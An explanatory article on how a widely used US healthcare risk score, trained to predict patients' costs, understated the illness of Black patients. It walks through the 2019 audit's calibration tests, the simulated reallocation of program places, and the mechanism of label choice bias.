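# Detecting bias in algorithmic decisions with machine-learning predictions: the case of a healthcare risk score

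## The risk score, the program it served and the terms of a bias audit

Health systems in the United States use risk scores, which a statistical model assigns to patients, to help decide who should get extra care. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used commercial score rated Black patients the same as White patients who were less ill. The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems used it to measure how much care the patient needed.

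A bias audit checks whether a score or a decision treats groups of people differently when it should not. Auditors can seldom see inside a commercial model, so they usually infer how it works from its results. The case studied by Obermeyer and colleagues is unusually instructive because they had the score's inputs, its outputs, the quantity it predicted and the same patients' later medical records.

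### What a care-management program offers

A care-management program gives patients with complex needs extra nursing, appointments and coordination. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, list dedicated nurses, social workers and community health workers among the staff. The daily work is easiest to see in a program at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, which Kodner (2015), in *Managing high-risk patients*, describes in detail. (It serves here only as an example of the type. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their own site as a large academic hospital and do not name it.)

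In the Boston program, a nurse case manager worked in a doctor's practice and looked after 180 to 220 patients. The nurse assessed each patient, wrote a care plan with the doctor, explained medications, reminded patients of appointments and arranged transport to them. When a patient went to the emergency department, the nurse received an email and a pager message, and then followed the patient through the hospital stay. A pharmacist, a mental health team and a specialist in end-of-life care supported the nurses.

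Such attention is expensive and scarce. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, paid the Boston program $120 per patient per month. Twelve case managers served the practices of 190 doctors. At the stated caseloads, they could take between 2,160 and 2,640 of the practices' 15,230 Medicare patients. The program therefore had to choose, and it chose largely by past cost, together with a Medicare index of illness that also forecasts spending. This was a reasonable method, and the doctors who reviewed the resulting lists agreed that these were their sickest and most complex patients.

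### Why prediction took the place of a harder question

Ideally, a program with few places would give them to the patients it would help most. Identifying those patients is a difficult causal question, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the program.

Some notation makes the difficulty plain. Let X be what the health system knows about a patient. Let Y(0) be the number of emergency visits and hospital stays the patient would have next year without the program, and Y(1) the number with it. There are then two ways to rank patients:

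- by risk, E[Y(0) | X], the expected number of visits if nothing is done;
- by benefit, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected number of visits that the program would prevent.

(E stands for an average, and the bar means "among people with".) Analysts can estimate risk from ordinary past records, but to estimate benefit they need a trial, or at least a credible comparison between similar patients who did and did not get the help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets out this contrast in general terms and uses the prediction of medical costs as one example.

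Health systems get around the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. If benefit always rises with risk, ranking patients by either one gives the same order, and a good forecast of risk is enough. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2015) gave this kind of problem its name, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer later co-wrote the 2019 study. The 2015 paper contrasts paying for a rain dance in a drought, which requires knowing whether dancing causes rain, with deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the effect of an umbrella is already known. Health systems treat care management like the umbrella decision, assuming they already know who will benefit and need only predict risk.

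This assumption can fail for individuals. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A patient in a coma on a ventilator has very high expected costs but, for the time being, almost nothing to gain from a nurse who arranges appointments. Someone who started insulin last week may have modest expected costs and a great deal to gain. The assumption is more accurate on average. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) plots estimated benefit against baseline risk in five datasets, and in most of them people at higher risk gain more, though risk leaves much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

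Sheth and colleagues also compared the two rankings in practice, among 9,266 adults in Washington State who were on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and in the top 30% by predicted risk. One group of clinics kept contacting patients in order of risk, while another switched to order of predicted benefit. After the switch, the second group had about 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months than expected from the comparison with the first group (95% confidence interval 72 to 113). The size of the effect should be treated with some caution because the clinics were not randomized and most of the authors work for Waymark, the company that delivered the care.

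It is also unclear how much these programs help anyone. The official evaluation of the Boston program reported fewer hospitalizations, lower mortality and savings of $2.65 for each dollar of fees, but no fall in readmissions. Randomized trials elsewhere have had conflicting results, according to *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*. In the best-known trial, of a program run by the Camden Coalition, researchers found no significant effect on readmissions within 180 days.

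None of this undermines the audit, because Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score against its stated goal and did not set out to show who benefits. That goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and they checked whether the score met it equally well for Black and White patients. One can also defend a preference for the neediest without any claim about benefit. Liu and colleagues point out that putting the most vulnerable first fits common ideas about need and what people deserve, and they ask only that institutions make the choice openly.

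### How the score worked

The model used a year of insurance claims, the records that doctors and hospitals send to insurers to get paid. These included each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. The developer deliberately left race out. The model predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Spending was convenient to use because every claim has a price. Liu and colleagues argue that the choice follows from the way institutions generate data, since health systems collect much of theirs to support billing, and not from naivety, as a machine-learning researcher might assume. Predicting spending was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

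The health system in the study computed a fresh score for each patient in each enrollment period and applied two thresholds:

- Above the 97th percentile, the system automatically identified the patient for enrollment.
- Above the 55th percentile, it referred the patient to their primary care doctor, who received background information from the medical record and the claims and considered whether the program would help.

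The score was therefore only one input to the decision. Doctors also used their judgment, and administrative rules mattered, such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the study's observations, well below the roughly 3% that the upper threshold alone would flag. But patients below the 55th percentile did not come to the doctor's attention by this route, so a score that was too low had real consequences.

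Health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, according to industry estimates from 2019. That figure covers the whole class of products, and the one under study was among the largest. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the results were published without naming the algorithm or its developer. The approach remains common. Sheth and colleagues report that Medicaid programs typically aim care management at 3% to 5% of enrollees and find them with scores that predict future cost or hospital use.

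### Terms and notation

An invented patient, Ruth, can illustrate the terms. She is 58, and the hospital uses her 2014 claims to calculate her risk score for 2015.

| Term | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Feature (X) | A piece of information that the model takes as input | Her age, her sex, and the diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and bills in her 2014 claims |
| Risk score (R) | The number the model gives each person, which ranks people for a decision | 80th percentile, so her doctor receives a referral |
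| Protected attribute (A) | A characteristic on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect | Race: she describes herself as Black, and the model does not receive this |
| Cost (C) | Total medical spending in the year the score refers to | $11,400 in 2015 |
| Health (H) | The number of active chronic conditions, meaning long-term illnesses that her records list as active that year | Four: diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anemia |
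| Label | The recorded variable that developers train a model to predict | C, her spending |
| Proxy label | A label that stands in for the quantity the decision is really about | C again, standing in for her need for care |
| Audit outcome (Y) | The outcome against which an audit judges the score | Either C or H, as the auditor chooses |

Nobody knows Ruth's C or H for 2015 when the hospital computes her score. The model learned from earlier patients, whose spending was already on record, and an auditor has to wait until the year is over to see both values for Ruth.

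Which attributes count as protected depends partly on law and partly on judgment. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that discrimination statutes list protected attributes for employment, credit and housing, and that in other areas the choice depends on history and context.

An *association test* is a statistical check of whether A is related to a score, a decision or an outcome. It compares groups, so it can't be run on Ruth alone. An auditor might include all patients, whatever their health, and compare the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile with the share of White patients above it. Or the auditor might include only patients who are alike in some respect, such as those who share Ruth's score, and compare how ill the Black and White patients among them are.

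*Calibration across groups* is the condition behind this last comparison. It holds when people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group:

E[Y | R = r, A = Black] = E[Y | R = r, A = White], for every score r.

The formula doesn't specify Y, and whether a score is calibrated can depend on which outcome the auditor chooses. Suppose that at the 80th percentile Black and White patides both go on to cost $11,000 on average, but the Black patients average 3.4 active chronic conditions and the White patients 2.7. (These numbers, like Ruth, are invented.) At that percentile, the score is calibrated with Y = C but not with Y = H. A report that a score is calibrated therefore means little until the reader knows which outcome was used.

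Mitchell and colleagues also describe a stricter condition for binary outcomes. For example, among people in each group with a score of 0.3, the outcome should happen to 30%. This condition can't be applied to a percentile score and a count of illnesses, because their units differ. The equality above requires only that the two groups match each other.

### Two meanings of "bias"

The audit looks for bias *against a group*, which means that a score or decision systematically disadvantages that group relative to others with an equally good claim. Statisticians use "bias" in a different sense, which doesn't involve groups or fairness. They call an estimation method biased if its results, averaged over many repeated samples, differ from the true value. In symbols, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ, where θ is the true value and θ̂ the estimate.

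Either can occur without the other. A model that overestimates everybody's spending by $1,000 is statistically biased, but the ranking of patients stays the same, and the program enrolls the same people. A model can also predict spending with no statistical bias for Black or White patients. If the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, that model will still rank Ruth below a White patient with the same four conditions. Her $11,400 is a correct record of what her care cost, and the error comes only from treating it as a measure of her need.

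Mitchell and colleagues make a related distinction between two kinds of bias in data. Statistical bias covers unrepresentative samples and faulty measurement, while societal bias covers objectionable social conditions that the data may record accurately. The two can overlap. Arrest records mismeasure crime, and where policing is unequal they mismeasure it more for some groups than for others. Better measurement would remove that error, but not the injustice in the conditions being recorded. The distinction matters when correcting a score. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows that imposing a fairness rule on a model without accounting for errors in its data can make the treatment of groups more unequal.

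## What the 2019 study compared and what it found

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score's calibration on two outcomes, health and cost. They checked first whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill in the year the score referred to, and then whether their care cost the same.

### The patients and how the study recorded race

The team worked with a large academic hospital and studied all its primary care patients under risk-based contracts from 2013 to 2015. (Under such a contract, a health system gains money if its patients cost less than expected and loses money if they cost more.) The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. On average each patient appears in about two years, which gives 11,929 patient-years for the Black patients and 88,080 for the White patients. (A patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year.)

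Everyone in the sample had insurance, 71.2% through commercial insurers and 28.8% through Medicare. Because those shares add up to 100%, the sample included no one whose only insurance was Medicaid. The study therefore describes patients who already had a doctor and a way to pay, and it does not measure any barriers that keep people out of primary care altogether. The average age was 50.9, and 63% were women.

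Race came from hospital records in which patients described themselves. The team sorted them in a fixed order:

1. Anyone who identified as Black counted as Black, including people who also gave another race.
2. Of the rest, anyone who gave a race or ethnicity other than White, such as Hispanic, went into separate groups. The main analysis leaves these patients out, and the supplement covers them.
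3. Everyone who remained counted as White.

This grouping gives a clear contrast between Black and White patients, but it has a limitation that Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge. Patients who are both Black and Hispanic count as Black, so the study cannot show whether they fared differently from other Black patients.

White patients outnumbered Black patients by about seven to one. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who took no part in the study, told Scientific American that this wasn't a problem because it reflects the data that exist. The imbalance makes the averages for Black patients less precise, but it doesn't make them systematically too high or too low.

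### What the data made possible

Testing a commercial model from outside can reveal a disparity without showing its cause. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues cite the finding that searches for distinctively Black names were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. Such an experiment can't determine whether the advertisers, the search company's model or the people who click cause the disparity.

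In this case the hospital's data included much more than the scores, and each part allowed a different analysis. With the scores alone, the team could only have compared averages for the two groups. The later medical records let them compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Because they also knew the label, the outcome the model was trained to predict, they could test how well the score predicted it, which is how they traced the problem to the use of cost as the label. The inputs let them train other models on the same information. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), a conference abstract that appeared nine months before the full article, Obermeyer and Mullainathan had already stressed how rare it was to have all these data together. The team did not have the national dataset on which the developer had trained the model.

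The developer had no part in the analysis, which the team finished before contacting the company. No confidentiality agreement limited what the team could publish, but privacy rules prevented them from releasing the patients' records. They published their code and a synthetic dataset, meaning artificial records that reproduce the statistical patterns of the real ones. Other researchers have since used the dataset to re-examine the score.

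### Why overall averages were not enough

Before any adjustment for the score, the two groups looked like this:

| Average per patient-year | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Total cost | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The Black patients were almost three years younger on average than the White patients, yet they had 58% more active chronic conditions. High blood pressure was active in 44% of their patient-years, against 29% for White patients, and diabetes without complications in 22%, against 8%. A few conditions, such as an underactive thyroid, were more common among the White patients (9% against 5%).

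Black patients received slightly higher risk scores than white patients on average. Their scores were low only relative to how ill they were. Scientific American incorrectly reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores.

Black patients made up 11.9% of the patient-years but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of the risk score, so a Black patient was about 1.6 times as likely as a White patient to be above this selection threshold. An auditor who looked only at these shares might have concluded that the score favored Black patients.

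Obermeyer and colleagues knew of several criteria they could use. One requires equal selection rates across groups, and another requires equal average scores across groups among people who turn out to have the same outcome. In general, a score can't satisfy all the criteria at once. They chose calibration because it most closely matches how the health system used the score. A doctor or administrator sees a number, takes it as a measure of need, and acts on it. If the same number corresponds to different levels of illness in White and Black patients, the person relying on it will misjudge their needs.

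### Same score, different health

For this test, the team grouped patient-years by score percentile and calculated the average number of active chronic conditions for each race within each group. The team counted conditions from diagnoses in the hospital's electronic records for the year of the score. Because a patient's data are similar from year to year, the team clustered its confidence intervals by patient, so that someone who appears three times doesn't count as three independent observations.

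Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. That is 26.3% more, a difference too large to attribute to chance (P < 0.001).

A count of conditions is a crude measure, however. It gives mild and severe diabetes the same weight, and it includes only what doctors have diagnosed and recorded. The team therefore turned to biomarkers, which are measurements of the body such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They chose five that show how severe the most common illnesses in the sample were:

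- systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading;
- HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months;
- creatinine, which rises when the kidneys are failing;
- LDL, or "bad", cholesterol;
- hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, which is low in anemia.

Among patients with the same score, Black patients had worse results than White patients on all five measures. Their systolic pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher. Their creatinine and cholesterol were also higher, and their hematocrit was lower. Cholesterol differed from the other measures because its overall averages were nearly equal (103.0 mg/dL for Black patients and 103.4 for White patients), and the gap appears only among patients with the same score.

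Obermeyer and colleagues used clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients to estimate what such gaps mean for mortality. A difference of 5.7 mmHg in blood pressure implies a 7.6% difference in mortality from all causes, and a difference of 0.6 points in HbA1c implies a 30% difference. The researchers did not count deaths in their own sample, so these figures indicate how serious the illness was, not how much harm the score caused.

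The biomarkers strengthen the case considerably because a blood sugar reading is much harder to explain by how doctors record diagnoses. A skeptic could attribute the count of conditions alone to doctors recording more diagnoses for Black patients.

### Could the program itself have produced the gap?

The audit measured health in the same year in which some patients were in the care-management program. This could distort the results, because the health system used the score to decide who got in. If the program quickly improved patients' health, those with high scores would look healthier than their scores implied, and the program's success would appear in the audit as a prediction error.

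The program could create a gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score only if it enrolled a larger share of the White patients or helped them more. If one in three patients of each race at the 97th percentile enrolled, and the program cleared up one condition for each enrolled patient, the average number of conditions would fall by a third of a condition in both groups, and the gap would stay the same.

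Obermeyer and colleagues ran several experiments that ruled out a large effect of the program on the health measures in the year of the score. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reports that the checks included a test of whether the program's effects differed by race, which found no difference. Two other facts support the same conclusion: enrolled patients accounted for only 1.3% of the observations, and the biomarker gaps appear along the whole range of scores, including below the 55th percentile, where the score did not lead to a referral.

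The program may still have affected costs. Guerdan and colleagues used the synthetic data to see how often cost is a misleading measure of a patient's health. They classed patients as having high or low costs and high or low illness, splitting each measure at the 55th percentile. Of all patients with low illness, 37% had high costs, compared with 64% of those enrolled in the program. Of all patients with high illness, 38% had low costs, compared with 13% of those enrolled.

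Closer supervision could explain this, since a nurse who arranges appointments also generates bills. But enrollment wasn't random, and selecting patients by predicted cost will tend to favor expensive ones whether or not the program adds to their bills. The comparison also includes only 452 enrolled patient-years. Guerdan and colleagues think the effect is unlikely to change the main results of the 2019 study, given the checks by race. Their point matters more to anyone training a new model on these records, because the outcomes of past enrollees partly reflect the care they received.

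### Same score, same cost

For the second calibration test, Obermeyer and colleagues used the same patients and scores and changed only the audit outcome. They took each patient's total medical spending from insurance claims and compared the averages for Black and White patients at each score level.

| Patients compared | Audit outcome | Black | White | Black patients' excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
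| At the 97th percentile | Active chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26.3% |
| At the median score | Cost | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3.0% |
| In the top 5% of scores | Cost | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4.4% |

The cost differences are small and in the same direction as the health difference. If anything, the score slightly underestimated Black patients' costs. But a gap of 3% or 4% is too small to suggest serious bias, and Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that the cost predictions favored neither group at any score.

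The score predicts cost about equally well for Black and White patients but understates how ill Black patients are. Both results are correct, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Checking the model only against its own label, which is the most natural test, would have missed the problem. The team found it only because they also measured patients' health, an outcome closer to the program's purpose, using a different source of data.

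### Where the score goes wrong

The calibration test shows a gap at a given score, but the gap could arise in two ways. Perhaps the score underestimates illness in very sick patients of any race, and more Black patients are very sick. Or perhaps it underestimates illness in Black patients even compared with White patients who have similar medical histories. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used the synthetic data to distinguish between these explanations.

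The researchers first converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, then subtracted the number each patient actually had to get the error. They sorted patient-years into five groups with similar features, using the previous year's illnesses, costs, tests and medications but not race. Finally, they examined the errors in each group, using records they had set aside for this step.

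Overall, the converted score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, close to the actual average of 1.36. But it underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients' (95% interval 0.47 to 0.82), which agrees with the original finding.

Both explanations were partly right. The score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, and overestimated it in the four healthier groups. The sicker group contained 49% of the Black patient-years and 33% of the White ones, so Black patients were more exposed to an error that affected both races. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients'. Modenesi and colleagues detected a racial gap in two of the other groups.

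These numbers come from artificial records, so the 2019 article remains the evidence about real patients. The reanalysis is useful mainly because it rules out the explanation that the score is poor at recognizing severe illness and race has nothing to do with the result.

### How many more Black patients would qualify?

A difference of one chronic condition is hard to translate into places in a program. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen if the gap in health disappeared. The procedure works as follows:

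1. Choose a threshold, such as the 97th percentile. The number of places above it stays fixed.
2. Take a White patient above the threshold and a Black patient below it.
3. Compare how many active chronic conditions the two turned out to have that year.
4. If the Black patient had more, swap them.
5. Continue until the next White patient to leave and the next Black patient to enter are equally ill.

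(The article prints the condition for a swap as H for the White patient being greater than H for the Black patient. That is right only if a higher H means better health. With H as a count of illnesses, as here, the inequality has to be reversed.)

NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from the foundation that funded the study, likewise describes a gradual replacement that starts from the existing list. In an invented example of this process, five patients are above the threshold: four White patients with 1, 2, 3 and 6 conditions, and one Black patient with 5. Three Black patients with 6, 4 and 3 conditions are below it.

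| Comparison | White patient above | Black patient below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 condition | 6 conditions | Swap |
| Second | 2 conditions | 4 conditions | Swap |
| Third | 3 conditions | 3 conditions | Stop |

The list still has five places, but Black patients now hold three of them, so their share has risen from 20% to 60%.

In the real data, the Black share at the 97th percentile threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, so almost 29 of every 100 places moved from a White patient to a Black patient. The share also rose at every other threshold above the 50th percentile.

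This became the study's best-known number. It refers to the patients whom the score identified automatically, not to those who enrolled in the program, of whom 19.2% were Black. The calculation also gives every chronic condition equal weight in determining who should get a place.

A bigger problem is that the simulation ranks patients by the illness they went on to have, which nobody knows when the score has to be calculated. Some patients fall ill without warning, and others with alarming records have few health problems that year, so even an excellent forecast will leave some sick people below the threshold and some healthy people above it.

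The swaps also go in only one direction, replacing White patients with Black ones. Suppose the example included a White patient below the threshold with seven conditions. He would be sicker than everyone on the list, but he could not be swapped in. Reversing the procedure, so that sicker White patients replaced healthier Black ones, would almost certainly raise the White share, because any score misranks some patients of both races. Even a score with no racial bias would therefore show some increase in the Black share under the original procedure. The rise to 46.5% combines the effects of bias and ordinary forecasting error, and the simulation can't separate them.

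None of this affects the calibration result, which compares averages and doesn't depend on the swaps. But 46.5% is not a realistic target for a better score. A more realistic guide is the model that the team later trained to predict chronic conditions, which ranked patients of both races using only information available in advance. Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group.

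## Why a score that predicts cost understated illness in Black patients

The score matched the costs of Black and White patients closely, yet it gave the same rank to Black patients who were sicker. That pattern points to the label. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, call the problem label choice bias, and they report that it was the most common kind of bias in the algorithms they examined. (Two of them, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, also wrote the 2019 study.)

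### What label choice bias is

Label choice bias is unequal treatment of groups that arises because the label departs from the intended target differently for each group. Here the target is health and the label is cost, so the departure appears as a difference in what equally ill patients cost:

E[C | H = h, A = Black] ≠ E[C | H = h, A = White].

This inequality describes only the label. It leads to unequal treatment if the score reproduces the difference, and whether it does depends on the model's inputs.

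Many errors in a label don't favor one group over another. If clerks mistyped bills at random, for example, cost would just be a noisier measure of health. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the error is purely random, giving a model more information still tends to improve its predictions of the true target. But when the error is systematic, an extra input can improve predictions of the label while worsening predictions of the target.

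Unrepresentative training data causes a different failure, in which the model has the right target but predicts it poorly for some groups. The *Playbook* gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that skin absorbs. It performed poorly in Black patients, probably because its developers had relied mainly on White patients. An auditor can find this failure by comparing a model's predictions with the label it was trained to predict, and the care-management score passed that test. The score's developer repeated the analysis on its national data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and confirmed that the score understated illness in Black patients, so the problem was not limited to one hospital.

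Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared underrepresentation with label bias by deliberately damaging training data. One of their models predicted who earns more than $50,000 a year. When trained on the original data, it recognized high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. Removing every woman from the training data widened the gap to 21 points. Keeping the women but mislabeling one in five of the high earners among them had the same effect, and mislabeling all the high-earning women widened the gap to 55 points. Removing the disadvantaged group significantly widened the gap in only two of eight such comparisons. Because the errors were artificial, the sizes of these effects don't carry over to the care score, but the experiments show that adding more people from a group can't make up for bad labels.

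A better-fitting model wouldn't have corrected the understatement, because even a model that forecast every patient's spending perfectly would reproduce any racial difference in spending. Cost models of this type do predict individual spending rather badly. *Prediction Models for Future High-Need High-Cost Healthcare Use*, a systematic review, cites R² values of 20.5% to 32.1% from the Society of Actuaries' comparison, which means the models explained between a fifth and a third of the variation in patients' costs. But such predictions can still be calibrated, because calibration concerns averages, which can be right even when many individual forecasts are far off.

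Label choice bias can arise without deliberate discrimination. The developer withheld race from the model and chose the same label as the rest of the industry. Discrimination may still have affected the label through the care that patients received before the model was built.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this mechanism is harder to detect than other causes of algorithmic bias. No automatic check on the data will reveal it, because someone first has to state what the model should predict. The *Playbook* lists several less obvious cases. For example, many clinics predict which patients will miss an appointment. The intended target is patients who choose not to come, but the label also includes patients who had no way to get there.

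### Black patients cost less at the same level of illness

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the yearly costs of Black and White patients with the same number of active chronic conditions. Black patients cost $1,801 less on average. Because a count gives cheap and expensive illnesses the same weight, the team also controlled for the specific illnesses, and the gap fell to $1,144. Differences in which illnesses each group had therefore explain a little over a third of the original gap. The rest is lower spending on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses.

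Black patients cost less than White patients at a given level of illness, but they cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. Suppose, for example, that each chronic condition costs $2,500 a year in a White patient and $2,000 in a Black patient. If White patients average two conditions and Black patients three, their average costs are $5,000 and $6,000.

In the real data, Black patients cost $902 more on average. If lower spending at equal health reduced that difference by $1,801, their greater burden of illness must have added roughly $2,700. The health system was therefore spending more on Black patients, but by much less than the difference in illness would imply. An auditor who looked only at average spending could miss this shortfall and might conclude that the extra spending already reflected their greater need.

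Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. This looks like less planned care and more treatment once an illness has become serious. Some of the difference reflects different illnesses, however, since kidney failure was active in 7% of Black patient-years and 3% of White ones.

Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research for two broad explanations of why a health system would spend less on Black patients than on other insured patients who are equally ill. One is poverty. A poor patient may live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave a job or a child, or not know that a symptom needs attention. Black patients are more likely to be poor, so these barriers affect them more often.

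The other explanation is that race affects care directly, through trust and doctors' behavior. In a trial in Oakland, California, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less, and some trace this partly to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Psychologists have also documented that doctors perceive Black patients differently, for instance in how much pain they think these patients can tolerate.

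The 2019 study doesn't estimate how much each channel contributes. The spending gap alone also doesn't show that Black patients received too little care, since White patients might have received too much. Both questions matter for improving care, but whatever the answers, the score understated Black patients' illness because less was spent on them than on equally sick White patients.

### From a gap in spending to a gap in health

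The invented rates can now show how the bias arises. Let a patient's cost be the number of conditions multiplied by a rate k that depends on the patient's group:

C = k × H, where k = $2,500 for White patients and $2,000 for Black patients.

Suppose the score R is a prediction of cost in dollars, and that it is right on average for each group. Among patients with a score of r, the average cost is then r in both groups. Dividing by k gives their average number of conditions:

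E[H | R = r, A] = r / k.

At a score of $10,000, White patients have 10,000 / 2,500 = 4 conditions and Black patients have 10,000 / 2,000 = 5. At every score, Black patients have 25% more conditions than White patients with the same score. If the program admits patients with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, it admits a White patient with four conditions but not a Black patient with the same four, whose predicted cost is $8,000.

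(The study found 26.3% more conditions at the 97th percentile, but the resemblance is a coincidence. Real costs don't rise in strict proportion to the number of conditions, and people with no chronic conditions still see doctors.)

The derivation assumes that the predictions are right for each group. It isn't obvious how a model that doesn't use race as an input could meet this assumption, and with some inputs it couldn't.

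Suppose a model receives only the number of conditions each patient has, in a population with equal numbers of Black and White patients at each level of illness. Its input doesn't show which rate applies to a patient, so its best prediction uses the average, $2,250 per condition. Everyone with four conditions gets a score of $9,000, which is $1,000 too low for the White patients and $1,000 too high for the Black patients. The score is therefore miscalibrated on cost, but it is calibrated on health because everyone with that score has exactly four conditions.

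Suppose the model instead receives last year's spending, and each patient's health and rate stay the same from year to year. A Black patient with four conditions cost $8,000 last year, so the model predicts $8,000 again. It never receives the patient's race, but last year's spending already reflects the lower rate.

| | White patient, 4 conditions | Black patient, 4 conditions | Black patient, 5 conditions | Calibrated on cost? | Calibrated on health? |
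|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | | |
| Score from number of conditions only | $9,000 | $9,000 | $11,250 | No | Yes |
| Score from last year's spending | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| Score from number of conditions and race | $10,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |

The bottom two rows are identical. Past spending does the same work as race, so removing race from such a model changes nothing.

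### Which inputs carried the difference

Many of the real model's inputs, such as past costs and procedures, reflect the use of care as well as illness. A patient who never reaches a specialist has no specialist procedures in the claims, however ill the patient is. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These predictors identify people who use a lot of health care, though none is relevant to stroke.

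The audit's cost comparison suggests that the score reflected most of the spending difference. If the model had in effect based its predictions only on health, Black patients would have cost noticeably less than White patients with the same score, but they cost slightly more. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because records that missed some of Black patients' illnesses could also have pushed their later costs above the prediction and hidden such a shortfall.

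Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues support the general mechanism. They measured how well a separate model could predict each person's group from the other inputs, using a scale (the AUC) where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the income data, where mislabeling all the high-earning women had such a large effect, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.93. In a dataset on employment, the AUC for predicting ethnicity was only 0.68, and the same kind of mislabeling widened the gap from 5 points to 9, a change that was not statistically significant. The inputs revealed too little about ethnicity for the model to separate the mislabeled group from the other, so it identified fewer people in both, much as the health-only model in the table averages the two rates. When the researchers removed the most revealing inputs, bad labels did less damage.

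Zanger-Tishler and colleagues offer a rule for deciding whether a developer who has only a cost label should remove past spending from the inputs. When predictions depend linearly on an input, including it does harm if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it is related to the label but is either unrelated to the true target or related to it in the opposite direction.

They explain the rule with criminal risk scores, which predict arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood and the other in a lightly policed one, the first has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there catch a larger share of them. This assumes that neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior. A model that knows the neighborhood will still predict more future arrests for the first person, which is correct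 for arrests but wrong as a prediction of crime.

Past spending fits the rule exactly in the invented example because, among patients with four conditions, it predicts cost but adds no information about health. For real patients, a count of conditions leaves out severity, so a patient with higher bills may well be sicker than another with the same diagnoses. Removing past spending could then lose useful information. But when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues removed it along with the demographic inputs, in a test on the 2019 study's synthetic data, the cost model found more patients with high needs and enrolled more Black patients.

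### Was health need the right aim?

The case against the score can be set out as an argument:

1. The score is meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs.
2. Black patients cost less than White patients with the same needs.
3. Patients with the same score go on to have about the same costs, whatever their race.
4. So Black patients have greater needs than White patients with the same score, and the score fails them at its own task.

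The statements about cost are based on measurements, and the audit also observed the difference in health directly. Whether that difference counts as bias depends on the score's purpose.

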